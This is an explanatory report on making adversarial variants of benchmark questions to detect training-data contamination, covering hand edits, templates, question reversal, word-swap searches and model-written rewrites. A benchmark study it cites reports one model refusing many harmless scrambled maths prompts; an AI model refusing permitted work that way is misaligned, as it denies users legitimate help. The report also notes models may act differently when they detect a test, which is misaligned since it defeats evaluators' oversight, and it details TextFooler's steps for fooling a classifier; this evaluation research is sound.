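# Automatic versus manual creation of adversarial benchmark variants: contamination, plausibility and cost

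## What is an adversarial variant of a benchmark question?

An adversarial variant is a test question for language models that has been altered so that a model relying on memory or a shortcut gets it wrong, while a competent solver still gets it right. Evaluators want such questions because public tests keep turning up in new models' training data, and a model that has already seen a question and its answer can score well without being able to solve it. People can write variants by hand, or programs, now mostly language models themselves, can write them in bulk, and the two methods go wrong in different ways.

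### Benchmarks, answer keys and leaks

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions plus a way of marking the answers. *Recent Advances in Large Language Model Benchmarks against Data Contamination* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) represents it as a triple, D = (X, Y, S), where X is the set of prompts, Y is the set of expected outputs, or answer key, and S is a function that scores a model's outputs against Y. An item is a single question with its expected answer, and a seed item is an item from which somebody makes a variant.

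The training cutoff of a model is the date at which its developer stopped collecting training text. Only questions published before the cutoff can be in that text, and outsiders can rarely find out whether a particular question is, because many developers keep their training data private. Questions can leak without anyone meaning to cheat, since benchmark authors post them online so that others can check them, and developers gather as much of the internet as they can. Chen and colleagues add that leaks can also happen later, during fine-tuning, when developers train a model further on examples that may closely resemble the test.

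Contamination is the presence of benchmark questions or answers in a model's training data. It can be exact, where a test question appears word for word, or what Chen and colleagues call syntactic, where the question appears with different punctuation, synonyms or phrasing. In their example, the model has trained on a request for a Python function that checks whether a number is prime, and the test puts one sentence about being a helpful code assistant before the same request. Researchers disagree about whether syntactic contamination should count, because it is hard to tell whether a model is recalling an answer or reasoning. Chen and colleagues count it, and if they are right, lightly rewording a question does little to protect against contamination.

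Suppose a model can solve a share *s* of a benchmark's questions unaided, a share *c* of the questions has leaked into its training data, and it recalls a leaked answer with probability *r*. If easy and hard questions leak equally often, its expected score is *s* + (1 − *s*)*cr*. With half the questions leaked and 80% recall, a model that can solve 60% of the questions unaided scores 76%, and one that can solve 30% scores 58%. Contamination raises the weaker model's score more, so a true gap of 30 points shrinks to 18. If only the weaker model had trained on the leaked half, and recalled all of it, it would score 65% and rank above the better model, which would score 60%.

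Some defences try to prevent the leak without changing the questions. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from NAAIMES, an international network of government bodies that test AI, recommends keeping the questions, the answers or both secret. NIST, the US standards agency, has set up a testing programme on the same principle, in which developers submit models to be run on data the developers never see. Another defence is the canary string, a unique marker that benchmark creators embed in their files so that developers can filter them out of training data. It works only if developers check for it. Variants are useful for tests that are already widely available online, where neither defence helps.

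### One puzzle and four rewrites

The following puzzle is probably in every language model's training data. A farmer must cross a river with a wolf, a goat and a cabbage, in a boat that holds the farmer and one of the three. The wolf will eat the goat if the farmer leaves them alone together, and the goat will eat the cabbage if the farmer leaves those two alone. What is the smallest number of crossings that brings everything over safely?

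The answer is seven crossings. Each trip out carries at most one item, so three items need at least three trips out and two back. Those five crossings would be enough only if the farmer never had to bring anything back. But the goat has to go first, because any other choice leaves a bad pair on the bank, and the second item would then be left alone with the goat while the farmer fetches the third. The farmer therefore has to bring an item back, which adds one trip out and one back. Seven crossings work if that item is the goat: goat over, return empty, wolf over, goat back, cabbage over, return empty, goat over.

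People have retold the puzzle since at least the 9th century. A Science News version replaces the farmer with a travelling showman and still takes seven trips. A model that replies "seven" may have reasoned as above or may have seen the answer many times during training, and we can't tell which from the reply alone. We treat the puzzle as a seed item, with "7" in the answer key, and consider four ways to rewrite it.

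A variant can change only the characters and objects in a puzzle. In the river-crossing puzzle, the wolf becomes a fox, the goat a hen and the cabbage a sack of grain, and the answer is still seven crossings. This defeats a model that has memorised only the exact wording, but it does little against one that recognises the story, and the fox-and-hen version is itself old. A more thorough rewrite replaces the whole story. *Beyond Memorization* (2026) does this for epistemic puzzles, in which characters work out facts from what other characters know or don't know. It keeps the logic of classics such as the Muddy Children but moves it to a safety inspection, a health screening and a singing contest. A search for earlier puzzles with those stories found none.

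In the **bigger boat** variant, the boat holds the farmer and all three items at once, so the answer drops to one crossing because the farmer never leaves the items unattended. The wording stays close to the original so that a model that recognises the puzzle but overlooks the change will answer "seven". *Easy Problems That LLMs Get Wrong* (Williams and Huckle, 2024) uses a version of this edit in which the boat has three secure separate compartments, which also keep the wolf from eating the goat during the crossing.

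Such edits can be tiny. *The Riddle Riddle* (Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues, 2026) alters a riddle in which a cowboy rides into town on Friday, stays three days and rides out on Friday, which is possible because Friday is the horse's name. In the altered version he rides out on Monday, and the only explanation needed is that Monday is three days after Friday.

A wrong answer to an edited question like this suggests that the model memorised the original, but doesn't prove it, because the model may simply be bad at the task. *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (Malek, Ge and colleagues, 2025) therefore adds a control. The original question has 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons, and when two of different colours meet, both turn into the third colour. It asks whether they can all end up the same colour. They can't, because each meeting changes the difference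 between two colour counts by either 0 or 3. For only one colour to remain, the other two counts must both reach zero, so their starting difference must be a multiple of three, and no two of 13, 15 and 17 differ by a multiple of three. If the 13 is changed to 15, the answer becomes yes, because every purple chameleon can meet a yellow one and they all turn maroon. The control keeps the logic of this easy version but changes the story, so that 31 Spurs fans, 31 Arsenal fans and 49 Chelsea fans convert each other to the third club. If a model fails on the edited chameleon question but succeeds on the football fans, it probably failed because it had memorised the original.

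The earlier arithmetic shows why the control is worth including. Suppose the edit changes the answer but not the difficulty, and the model outputs the old answer whenever it recalls it. Its score on the variants is then *s*(1 − *cr*). The model that could solve 60% of the questions and scored 76% on the leaked originals now scores 36%. The 40-point drop is good evidence of memorisation, but 36% is no better than 76% as an estimate of the 60% the model could solve.

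Suppose the rewriter adds a rule that the wolf also eats cabbage but leaves the answer key at seven crossings. Now no two items can be left together without the farmer, so he has no legal first move and the puzzle has no solution. A model that works this out and answers "impossible" is marked wrong, while a model that recites "seven" is marked right.

This has happened in published work. *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) tested models on a larger relative of the puzzle, in which pairs of people cross in a boat with three seats. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) pointed out that a boat with *k* seats can bring *N* pairs across only if *k* is at least 4 or *N* is at most 2*k* − 1. Three seats are therefore enough for five pairs but no more, and the test went beyond five. The original team replied that most models had already failed at three pairs, where a solution exists and takes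 11 moves. That is a fair defence of their conclusion, but the cases with more than five pairs had no solution and so could not measure anything.

An unsolvable puzzle isn't necessarily faulty. *LLM+AL* (2025) includes 17 planning problems, three of which have no solution, and the right response to those three is to decline to produce a plan. The hungrier wolf puzzle would be a good variant if its answer key were "impossible". It would also work if the boat could carry two items at a time, as in a version told in parts of Africa, and the answer would then be three.

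Finally, a rewriter who wants a modern setting might have a logistics manager move a forklift, a payroll report and a tray of yoghurt across a car park in a lift that holds the manager and one of the three. If the manager leaves them alone together, the forklift eats the report and the report eats the yoghurt. The rules match the original one for one and the answer is still seven, but nobody would ask this question.

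### Validity, plausibility and difficulty

The rewrites differ in validity, plausibility and difficulty, which are easy to confuse. An item is valid if it is answerable, unambiguous and paired with the right answer. It is more plausible the more it reads like something that could occur outside a test. Its difficulty is how hard it is for a solver who works from the text.

| Version | Fewest crossings | Answer key | Valid | Plausible | Difficulty when read afresh |
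|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wolf, goat, cabbage (seed item) | 7 | 7 | yes | as a folk tale | moderate |
| Fox, hen, grain | 7 | 7 | yes | as a folk tale | same as the seed item |
| Boat holds everyone | 1 | 1 | yes | as a folk tale | trivial |
| Wolf also eats cabbage | no solution | 7 | no | as a folk tale | meaningless, as the right answer loses the mark |
| Forklift, report, yoghurt | 7 | 7 | yes | no | same logic, odder rules to keep in mind |

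A reader who skims a set of variants for oddness will miss broken ones like the hungrier wolf variant, which is worthless even though it reads as naturally as the original. A solver program that checks every answer key will pass the forklift variant because its key is correct, even though therewritten question is absurd.

Ambiguity is the subtler threat to validity. Fascendini and colleagues had planned to accept only the intended answer to each riddle, but they found that some of their altered riddles had a second sensible answer, which they marked as correct in their main analysis. Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues (2025), in *PHANTOM RECALL*, rewrote open questions to prevent this. One of their riddles asks how a dog crossed a river on a hot, rainy day without wetting its fur or using a bridge. The closed version asks which is more likely, that the river is frozen or that the dog is bald.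 This rules out other answers but gives a guesser an even chance of being right.

Plausibility matters because a test score should indicate something about how a model performs outside the test. NAAIMES advises evaluators to approximate real conditions where they can and to avoid contrived scenarios. It also warns that a model may behave differently when something in the input suggests an evaluation. An implausible detail, such as a carnivorous forklift, is a fairly strong hint that the input is a test.

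A variant can be hard for models without being hard for people. The bigger boat, for example, makes the puzzle easier for anyone who reads it but harder for a model that overlooks the change. Williams and Huckle accepted a question only if it was easy for the average adult and at least one of their chosen models got it wrong. A target model is one whose failures decide which variants are kept or shape how the writer words them. Low scores for target models are therefore partly a product of the selection. NAAIMES notes that items that are too easy or too hard are no use for comparing models, and this applies to variants as much as to originals.

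### Neighbouring kinds of question

A paraphrase is also a variant, but a weak one for detecting memorization. It changes the wording but keeps all the information needed to solve the question, so it can detect memorization only in a model that needs the original wording to recall the answer.

A variant is a changed version of a particular seed item, so a new question of the same kind is not a variant. Someone who writes a new river-crossing puzzle with different passengers and rules tests the same skill and probably avoids contamination, but has no seed item to compare it with. New questions are good for estimating how a model does on river crossings in general, which NIST distinguishes from accuracy on one fixed benchmark. Comparing a seed item with its variant has a narrower purpose, which is to measure how a particular change affected the result.

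The word "adversarial" can also suggest an attack, because in security work an adversarial prompt is meant to make a model misbehave, for instance by getting it to comply with a request it would otherwise refuse. NAAIMES calls that red-team testing and distinguishes it from tests of capability. An adversarial variant of a benchmark question requests nothing harmful, and the model responds correctly by giving the right answer.

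### The case for people and the case for programs

A hand-written variant is one whose wording and answer a person composed. Someone who knows the wolf puzzle can predict how a lazy solver will answer it and choose a single change, such as a bigger boat, that makes that answer wrong. The same person will probably notice that the puzzle has no legal first move if the wolf also eats cabbage, and that a version in which a forklift eats something makes no sense. The drawback is the labour involved. For their closed questions, Mukhopadhyay and colleagues had one annotator propose a new wording, tried it on the models, looked for loopholes in the replies, and repeated this until the annotators agreed. They made 149 variants of 25 puzzles, and say that checking a larger set as thoroughly would be expensive. A published variant can also leak like any other question, and then someone has to repeat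 the work.

An automatic variant is written by a program or a language model rather than a person, and a language model used this way is called the generator. The main argument for automatic variants is volume, since a generator can rewrite the river puzzle a thousand times in an afternoon for little money, and do it again when the next model comes out. But a generator can also add the rule about the cabbage and leave the old answer, seven, in the answer key, or write a question like the one with the forklift. It can change names and scenery and leave every question as easy to recognise as before. It can also write questions that happen to suit its own phrasing and reasoning, which gives it an unfair advantage over other models on the test, known as self-bias. People can catch some of these problems afterwards, and the two methods are easy to combine. Malek and colleagues edited their chameleon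 puzzle by hand, had models retell it in new settings, then checked the retellings and corrected them where necessary. Each check, however, uses up some of the time and money that the generator saved.

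## How are variants made by hand, by rule and by language model?

Every variant needs new wording and a correct answer, and the ways of making variants differ mainly in who or what supplies them. The five procedures described here range from a researcher editing one question at a time to a language model rewriting thousands. Most of them can start from the same seed item, a question in *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024). The question is how much a 60-minute call costs from a phone booth that charges 60 cents a minute for the first 10 minutes and 50 cents a minute after that. The first 10 minutes cost 6 dollars and the other 50 cost 25 dollars, so the answer is 31 dollars.

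### Editing by hand

An editor can change a single number, such as the length of the call. If the call lasts 8 minutes, the cheaper rate never applies and the answer is 8 × 60 cents, or 4.80 dollars. A solver who repeats the old steps charges the first 10 minutes at 60 cents, adds the remaining −2 minutes at 50 cents, and gets 5 dollars. The editor writes both the question and the answer, and has to understand the question well enough to see that the old steps will fail.

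*Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020) sets out a routine for editing test questions by hand. A contrast set is a group of slightly different versions of one test question, usually with different right answers. Gardner and colleagues argue that the people who created a dataset are the best people to write its contrast sets. The creators list the skills that the dataset should test, draw questions from the test set, and change each one just enough to change its answer. In one dataset, a model has to judge whether a sentence about two photographs is true. The original, true sentence describes two chow dogs of similar colour and pose, face to face in one image. Replacing "two" with "three", or the dogs with cats, makes it false. An editor can also leave the sentence alone and swap a photograph.

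The edits are small so that any accidental clues in the original remain in the edited version. In DROP, a reading test that involves counting and arithmetic, 2 is the most common answer to "how many" questions, and questions about the order of events usually follow the order of the passage. A model can score well by learning these patterns. Gardner and colleagues reversed the order of events, swapped words such as "shortest" and "longest", and added steps to the arithmetic. The model they tested scored 79.9 on the original questions and 54.2 on the edited ones. They edited ten datasets in all, and scores fell on every one, by 4.6 to 25.7 points.

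An edit can also make a question harder or less clear for everybody. To check for this, the researchers answered at least 100 questions from each of four datasets, before and after editing, and nobody answered questions they had edited. Their scores fell by 0.4, 1.2, 3.0 and 6.8 points. The largest fall was on Quoref, which tests who or what a phrase refers to. The model lost 15.1 points there, so perhaps almost half of its loss was unrelated to shortcuts.

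Most edits took one to three minutes. Edits to a grammar dataset took about 15 minutes each, because the editor also had to mark up the structure of the new sentence.

Gardner and colleagues advise editors not to watch a model's answers while they work, since the edits would then tend to target that model's weaknesses. Khashabi, Khot and Sabharwal (2020), in *More Bang for Your Buck*, instead paid crowd workers to change up to four words in a yes/no question about a passage so that the answer flipped, and to keep trying until the language model RoBERTa was unsure of the answer. Three workers then answered each new question, with "cannot be inferred" as a third option, and the team threw out questions on which they disagreed. Workers also checked that each question made sense without the other versions. Each edited question cost about 20 cents. The team wanted the questions for training, where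 a bias towards one model's weaknesses does less harm than in a test for comparing models.

Rewriting mathematics problems requires more expensive editors. For *MATH-Perturb*, Huang, Guo and colleagues (2025) recruited twelve PhD students to rewrite the hardest problems in MATH, a benchmark of American school competition problems. For each problem, an annotator wrote two variants, changing the answer in both but as little of the text as possible. The method that solves the original problem also solves the "simple" variant but fails on the "hard" one.

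In one of the original problems, ten people sit at a round table, three are chosen at random, and the task is to find the probability that they sit in consecutive seats. There are 120 possible trios and 10 of them are consecutive, so the answer is 1/12. In the hard variant, the three give presentations in a specific order, and the second presenter must sit next to both the first and the third. The trio must therefore be consecutive with the second presenter in the middle. This is true for a third of consecutive seatings, so the answer is 1/36. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved the variant in half of 20 attempts. In 30% of its failures, it treated the new condition as equivalent to the old one and then followed the old solution.

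The annotators checked their own work, and a second annotator checked each answer. The team also reviewed every problem where the model o1-mini's answer differed from the answer key. This check misses any wrong key that matches o1-mini's answer, though both annotators would also have to miss the error. The final set has 279 problems with two variants each.

The scores below, in per cent, are from early 2025 and are now history.

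| Model | Originals | Simple variants | Hard variants |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 94.3 | 95.0 | 78.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 92.5 | 91.0 | 78.1 |
| GPT-4o | 67.0 | 62.0 | 39.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.5 | 58.4 | 38.7 |

The headline drops for the first two models, 16.5 and 12.9 points, compare the hard variants with the simple ones. Compared with the originals, the drops are 15.8 and 14.3 points.

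It is unclear how much of this drop is due to memorisation, because the hard variants require harder mathematics by design and even a model with no memory of MATH would lose points. Huang and colleagues read 20 wrong answers from each of two models and attributed 40% of o1-mini's and 25% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's to memorised methods. These percentages are weak evidence because they represent only eight and five answers. For 15 of the 18 models, less than a tenth of the errors on hard variants matched the answer to the original problem.

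The simple variants give cleaner evidence, because their solution method and difficulty hardly differ from the originals. The older model MetaMath-13B solved 32.3% of the originals that came from MATH's public training set, but only 7.3% of their simple variants. On problems from the test set, it solved 5.2% of the originals and 7.8% of the simple variants. It had evidently learned something about the training problems that no longer helped when the numbers changed.

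Nobody seems to have published a rerun of MATH-Perturb on models from 2026. The best models have little room left to improve on MATH, its seed benchmark. Vals AI no longer adds models to *MATH 500* (2026), its leaderboard for a sample of MATH problems, because scores have saturated. Gemini 3 Pro led it in January 2026 with 96.4%.

### Templates and other rules

A template is a question with variables in place of its names and numbers, plus a formula for the answer. A person writes the template once, and a program can fill it in any number of times. The phone call question could become "A phone booth charges *p* dollars a minute. After *t* minutes, the price drops to *q* dollars a minute. How much does an *n*-minute call cost?" The formula is *tp* + (*n* − *t*)*q*. Here are four ways to fill it in, with amounts in dollars.

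| *p* | *t* | *q* | *n* | Formula gives | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 10 | 0.50 | 60 | 31.00 | the seed item |
| 0.80 | 15 | 0.60 | 40 | 27.00 | a sound variant |
| 0.60 | 10 | 0.50 | 8 | 5.00 | wrong, because the call costs 4.80 |
| 0.50 | 10 | 0.60 | 60 | 35.00 | the price "drops" from 0.50 to 0.60 |

The third row uses the same 8-minute call that made a good variant by hand. In a template it makes a broken one, because the program, like the lazy solver, follows the old steps without checking whether they still apply. The template writer therefore has to add conditions, here *n* > *t* and *p* > *q*, and forgetting one can spoil many questions at once.

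Mirzadeh and colleagues wrote templates for 100 questions from the test set of GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school word problems, and filled in each one 50 times. They often required the numbers to divide evenly so that the answer would be a whole number. Programs then checked that no original number remained in the template, and that the original numbers met all the conditions and gave the original answer. People read ten random questions from each template. A person looked again at any question that fewer than two of the tested models solved.

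The results, now dated, varied by model. Gemma 2 9B solved 87.0% of the 100 originals and on average 79.1% of the variants, and Phi-3.5-mini dropped from 88.0% to 82.1%. GPT-4o's score hardly changed, from 95.0% to 94.9%, and o1-mini's rose from 93.0% to 94.5%. Changing only the names affected scores less than changing the numbers.

Extra clauses can also be added to the templates. In the phone question, one extra clause lowers the price again, to 30 cents a minute, after 25 minutes, so the call costs 24 dollars. A second takes 25% off any bill over 10 dollars, which reduces the cost to 18 dollars. Phi-3.5-mini's score fell to 64.8% with one extra clause and 44.8% with two, while GPT-4o's fell to 93.9% and 88.0%. The longer questions take more steps to solve, so a lower score on them is weak evidence of memorisation.

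The biggest drops in accuracy came from adding clauses that don't affect the answer. In one question, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The correct total is 190, but both o1-mini and Llama 3 8B subtracted the five small ones and answered 185. On questions like this, o1-preview's accuracy fell from 96.0% on the originals to 77.4%, and Phi-3-mini's fell from 85.0% to 18.0%.

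Later work has weakened both findings. The 100 originals are a small sample. If we treat them as a random draw, a model whose true score is 87% could score anywhere from about 80% to 94% by chance. Mirzadeh and colleagues used a test that ignores this uncertainty, and they concede that their results are not significant under the test their critics prefer. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (2026) reports a reproduction in which the drop from originals to variants was statistically significant for 40% of the models. Gemma 2 9B again lost 7.9 points, though from a lower original score of 69.0%. That drop has a p-value of 0.024 on its own and 0.43 after correction for the number of tests.

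Some of the clauses meant to be irrelevant could reasonably affect the answer. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic*, a LessWrong post, describes a March 2026 rerun on two Claude models, Opus 4.6 and Haiku 4.5, and on the older GPT-4o. The big drop reappeared at first, but shrank drastically once the author removed questions with such clauses. One of the published questions asks how much more ten loaves cost than ten muffins "if we plan to donate 3 loaves of sourdough and 2 muffins". The intended answer ignores the donation, but a careful reader may well wonder why it is mentioned.

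Altered questions still lower some recent models' scores. *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?* (2026) covers CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about what short programs do. When the programs' inputs were changed, GPT-5.2's score fell from 99.1% to 79.6%, while Gemini 3 Pro stayed at 99% and the much smaller GPT-5 Nano at 97%. A drop like GPT-5.2's may therefore reveal more about one model than about language models in general.

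Rules can also scramble a question without changing its content. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) applies 13 such rules to problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition. One rule reverses the letters of every word, another writes the text in a zigzag, and a third mixes two problems together word by word. The prompt explains the rule, and a program can restore the original exactly, so the old answer is still right. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 kept most of their accuracy. Open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, lost up to 54% of their accuracy on average. Claude Opus 4.6 refused many of the prompts, and these refusals lower its score but don't measure its mathematical ability. Golikov and colleagues chose fixed rules partly because rewrites by a language model vary from run to run and may be invalid.

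### Asking the question backwards

A person has to write the formula for a template. *REVERSEMATH* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by hiding one number in the question, stating the old answer as a fact, and asking for the hidden number. If we hide the 60 in the phone question, the new problem is to work out how long a 31-dollar call lasted. Nobody needs to compute the answer, because it's the 60 we hid.

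The hidden number always answers the reversed question, but other numbers may too. If the original answer is *y* = *f*(*v*, *w*), where *v* is the hidden number and *w* is everything else in the question, the reversed question has a single answer only if no other value of *v* gives the same *y*. In the longest phone question, for example, bills over 10 dollars get a discount, and the call costs 18 dollars after it. If we hide the 10 and ask for the threshold, any number below 24 is a correct answer.

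A program picks the number to hide. A language model, Gemini 3 Flash, then rewrites the result as a natural question. Its instructions are to leave the other numbers unchanged, add no new facts and not mention a hidden number. Gemini 3 Flash also verifies the new question by trying to solve it, and can instead report that the question gives away its answer or has more than one answer. The question is kept only if the verifier's answer matches the hidden number. Otherwise the program tries again, up to a set limit.

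The leak check is meant to catch problems such as one that asks how many ways seven people can sit at a round table if no two of the 3 people Pierre, Rosa and Thomas may sit together. If we hide the 3, anybody can recover it by counting the names.

The procedure found an acceptable reversal for 96 of 100 GSM8K problems, all 100 problems from MATH, and 28 of 30 in each of two years of AIME. These rates are high partly because the program can retry, and they count questions that passed the verifier, which is a weaker standard than confirmation by a person. The verifier also limits how difficult the questions can be, because the procedure discards any sound question that Gemini 3 Flash can't solve. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest human review to recover such questions.

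Reversing a question has no consistent effect on its difficulty. Mixtral 8x7B's score fell from 57.4% to 42.9% on GSM8K, while Qwen3-32B's rose slightly on both GSM8K and the MATH problems. Gemma 3 12B's score rose from 14.3% to 46.4% on AIME 2025, but that set has so few problems that a few easy reversals could account for much of the gain. All the models compared had open weights, so these results are weak evidence about the strongest models of 2026.

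Reversal makes one kind of memorisation easy to spot, because a model that recites the original answer is repeating a number from the question. The model's answer matched the original answer in only 2.9% of cases for the MATH problems and 0.4% for AIME 2025. Some matches will be coincidences, but one is hard to explain that way. The model worked out the correct answer, −1, rejected it because a number of feet can't be negative, and gave 20 instead, which was the answer to the original problem.

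### Swapping words until the model fails

*Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019) introduced TextFooler, a program that works on a different kind of question. The target model picks a label for a text, such as whether a film review is positive or negative, and gives a confidence score for each label. TextFooler rewrites the text until the label changes. It would find little to change in the phone question, since 60 has no synonyms.

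First the program finds out which words matter. It deletes each word in turn, runs the target model on the remaining text, and records how much the model's confidence in the correct label falls. It then ranks the words by the size of that drop and ignores words such as "the" and "none".

The program starts with the most important word and looks up to 50 near-synonyms in a table that represents words as lists of numbers. It discards those with a different part of speech and those that, according to another model, change the meaning of the sentence too much. It then tries each remaining candidate on the target model. If any of them change the label, the program keeps whichever of these is closest in meaning to the original and stops. Otherwise, it keeps the candidate that lowers the target model's confidence most and moves on to the next word in the ranking.

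One negative review describes characters "cast in impossibly contrived situations" and "totally" estranged from reality. TextFooler replaced "contrived situations" with "engineered circumstances" and "totally" with "fully", and the target model then classified the review as positive. BERT, a language model from 2018, correctly classified 90.9% of a sample of IMDb film reviews. After TextFooler replaced an average of 6.1% of the words, BERT's accuracy fell to 13.6%. The search took about 1,100 queries to the model per review. On a set of shorter reviews, BERT's accuracy fell from 86.0% to 11.5% when the program targeted particular words, but only to 68.3% when it chose words at random.

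The program changes the wording but keeps the old label, which is sometimes wrong for the new text. Jin and colleagues had people label 100 rewritten texts from each of two datasets. Their labels matched those for the originals 92% of the time for film reviews, but only 85% for SNLI, where the task is to judge whether one sentence follows from another. For example, "A kid is running" follows from "A kid in a red hat is running". If the first sentence is changed to "A girl is running", it no longer follows, so a model that changes its answer is right but is marked wrong. The program also produces bad English, such as "One man testify the ransom money to the other".

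A search against one model also finds weaknesses peculiar to that model. Two older types of model still correctly classified about 85% of the reviews that had fooled BERT. Evaluators who want a fairer test can therefore search against several models at once.

### Rewriting freely and filtering

Generating variants with a language model is the least constrained procedure. An evaluator gives the model a seed item and asks for a new version, which may be a new story with the same answer or a change that makes the old answer wrong. The evaluator then collects several candidates, filters them, and keeps one.

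Suppose we ask for a new story for the phone question, and the generator returns this: "A print shop charges 60 cents a page, and for orders of more than 10 pages the price drops to 50 cents a page. How much do 60 pages cost?" This reads well and is probably more realistic than a phone booth, but the new wording also changes the math problem. Most people would apply the discount to the whole order and get 30 dollars, while the answer key still has 31.

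The answer to a variant can come from three places. If the variant is meant to keep the original's meaning, the evaluator can reuse the original answer, but the print shop example shows that this answer may no longer be correct. The generator can write an answer along with the question, but then a single misunderstanding can introduce errors into both. A separate solver, such as another model or a program, can also work out the answer from the new text alone. This would catch the error in the print shop example, provided the solver interprets the text as a customer would.

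Grade-school arithmetic suits this procedure because each question has one numerical answer that a program can compare exactly. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) describes a recent pipeline of this kind, which starts from the same 100 seed items as GSM-Symbolic and checks its variants for validity.

Evaluators ask for several candidates because some will fail the filter. If the acceptance rate, the share of candidates that pass, is *a*, and candidates pass or fail independently, the chance that at least one of *k* passes is 1 − (1 − *a*)^*k*. With an acceptance rate of 60%, three candidates give a 94% chance of a usable variant. In practice the chance will often be lower, because a generator that misreads a seed item is likely to do so again.

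Some filters keep a candidate only if a target model gets it wrong, which can also select for questions with wrong answer keys. Suppose a generator writes 100 candidates, 10 of which have a wrong answer in the key. A target model that solves 90% of the sound questions fails on 9 of them. It is also marked wrong on all 10 broken ones, because its correct answers don't match the key. The filter keeps 19 questions, and more than half of them are broken. If the model solves 99% of the sound questions, about 11 survive and 10 of those are broken. A filter that selects for difficulty therefore needs a separate check of the answers, and this need grows as models improve.

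The filter also affects the reported result. *GSM-SEM* (2026) gives results for rewritten GSM8K questions at six levels of filtering, from none to the strictest. With no filter, Grok 3 scored 1.1% lower than on the originals, a difference that could easily be chance. With the strictest filter, it scored 14.0% lower. Llama 4 Maverick's loss rose from 1.4% to 12.4%. The size of a drop therefore means little unless we know which variants the filter accepted.

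The table sets out what people still have to do in each procedure.

| Procedure | Who or what writes the wording | Where the answer comes from | What typically goes wrong | Human labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert editing | a person | the same person, with a second person to check | the edit makes the question harder or less clear for everyone | one to three minutes per edit for most of Gardner and colleagues' datasets and 15 for grammar; specialists for mathematics |
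| Templates | a person writes the template, a program fills it in | a formula that a person wrote | a missing condition spoils many questions at once | one template per seed item, plus reading a sample (ten questions per template in GSM-Symbolic) |
| Inversion | a language model, from a question with a hidden number | the hidden number | several numbers fit, or the text gives the number away | none per question once the prompts exist; optional review of rejects |
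| Word-level search | a program that swaps synonyms | the old label, on trust | the swap changes the meaning or breaks the grammar | none per question, but people have to check a sample of labels |
| Free rewriting | a language model | the old answer, the generator or a separate solver | the new story changes the problem and the key doesn't follow | writing the prompt and the filter, then checking some or all of the survivors |

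## Do variants cancel the advantage of having seen the original questions?

Lightly rewording a leaked question does little to cancel the advantage of a model that has trained on it. *The Emperor's New Clothes in Benchmarking?* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared 20 automatic ways of rewriting test questions, and none of those that kept the meaning worked on every test. Rewrites that changed the meaning cancelled most of the advantage, but the new questions often tested something else. The experiment used deliberately contaminated models because a lower score on variants doesn't prove that a model had memorised the originals, as the variants may be harder.

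### Harder questions look like lost memories

Imagine two copies of a model, a clean one and one that has also trained on the benchmark. The contaminated copy's advantage on a set of questions is its score minus the clean copy's score. The added difficulty of the variants is the clean copy's score on the originals minus its score on the variants. When the contaminated copy moves from originals to variants, its score falls by

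drop = advantage on the originals + added difficulty − advantage left on the variants

Suppose the earlier model, which can solve 60% of the questions unaided and scores 76% on the leaked originals, is tested on harder variants. The clean copy scores 50% on them and the contaminated copy 60%. The contaminated copy's score has dropped by 16 + 10 − 10 = 16 points (the original advantage, plus the added difficulty, minus the remaining advantage). It now matches the clean copy's score on the originals, so an evaluator could easily conclude that the variants had cancelled the contamination, although the contaminated copy still has a 10-point advantage. The opposite mistake is just as easy to make if the variants are so easy that both copies score 76%. No advantage is left, but the contaminated copy's score hasn't changed, so the variants seem to have had no effect.

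For a commercial model, evaluators usually have no copy trained without the original questions, so they can measure only how far the score drops from the originals to the variants, as with the hard variants in MATH-Perturb and the longer questions in GSM-Symbolic.

Even trivial rewording can change the difficulty. Mehrbakhsh, Garigliotti and colleagues (2024), in *Confounders in Instance Variation for the Analysis of Data Contamination*, asked GPT-4 for ten ways of requesting the sum of two numbers and discarded three ambiguous ones. They tested the other seven on Llama 2 7B with 1,000 pairs. The model did best when asked to "find the sum of" and worst when asked to "perform an addition operation on the numerical values".

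Next they trained the model on 700 of the pairs, each in one of the seven phrasings, and held back 300. At some lengths, the model did better on unseen sums in an easy phrasing than on sums it had trained on in a hard one. Comparing those two sets would have shown no sign of contamination, even though the model had trained on the answers. They tested only a small model on one task, and the training probably improved its addition in general as well as its memory of particular sums, but the problem of unequal difficulty doesn't depend on either limitation.

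The same experiments give a reason to doubt paraphrasing as a defence against contamination. Mehrbakhsh and colleagues trained one copy of the model on four phrasings of each sum and another on a single phrasing repeated four times. On three phrasings new to both copies, the copy trained on four phrasings averaged 61.4% and the copy trained on one averaged 71.0%. The model could therefore learn from a single wording and still answer sums worded differently. They suggest that when the wording stays the same, training can concentrate on the addition.

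### Looking for the old answer

One way to avoid the problem of difficulty is to count how often a model gives the original answer to an altered question, as Huang and colleagues did for MATH-Perturb.

Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners*, tried this with three models of 7 to 32 billion parameters that had learned to reason from the outputs of DeepSeek-R1. They used 250 GSM8K problems in English and ten other languages. For each model and language, they kept only the problems the model solved at least once in ten attempts without writing out any reasoning. Memorization is an obvious possible explanation for those successes. They then changed one number in each problem so that the answer should change too.

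In English, the models gave the old answer to 27–32% of the edited questions when they had to answer at once, and to 16–25% when they could reason first. In Swahili, they gave it to 37–52% without reasoning. These figures are upper limits, because the old answer was still correct for about a tenth of the edited questions. Ten attempts also give a model more chances to give the old answer by accident.

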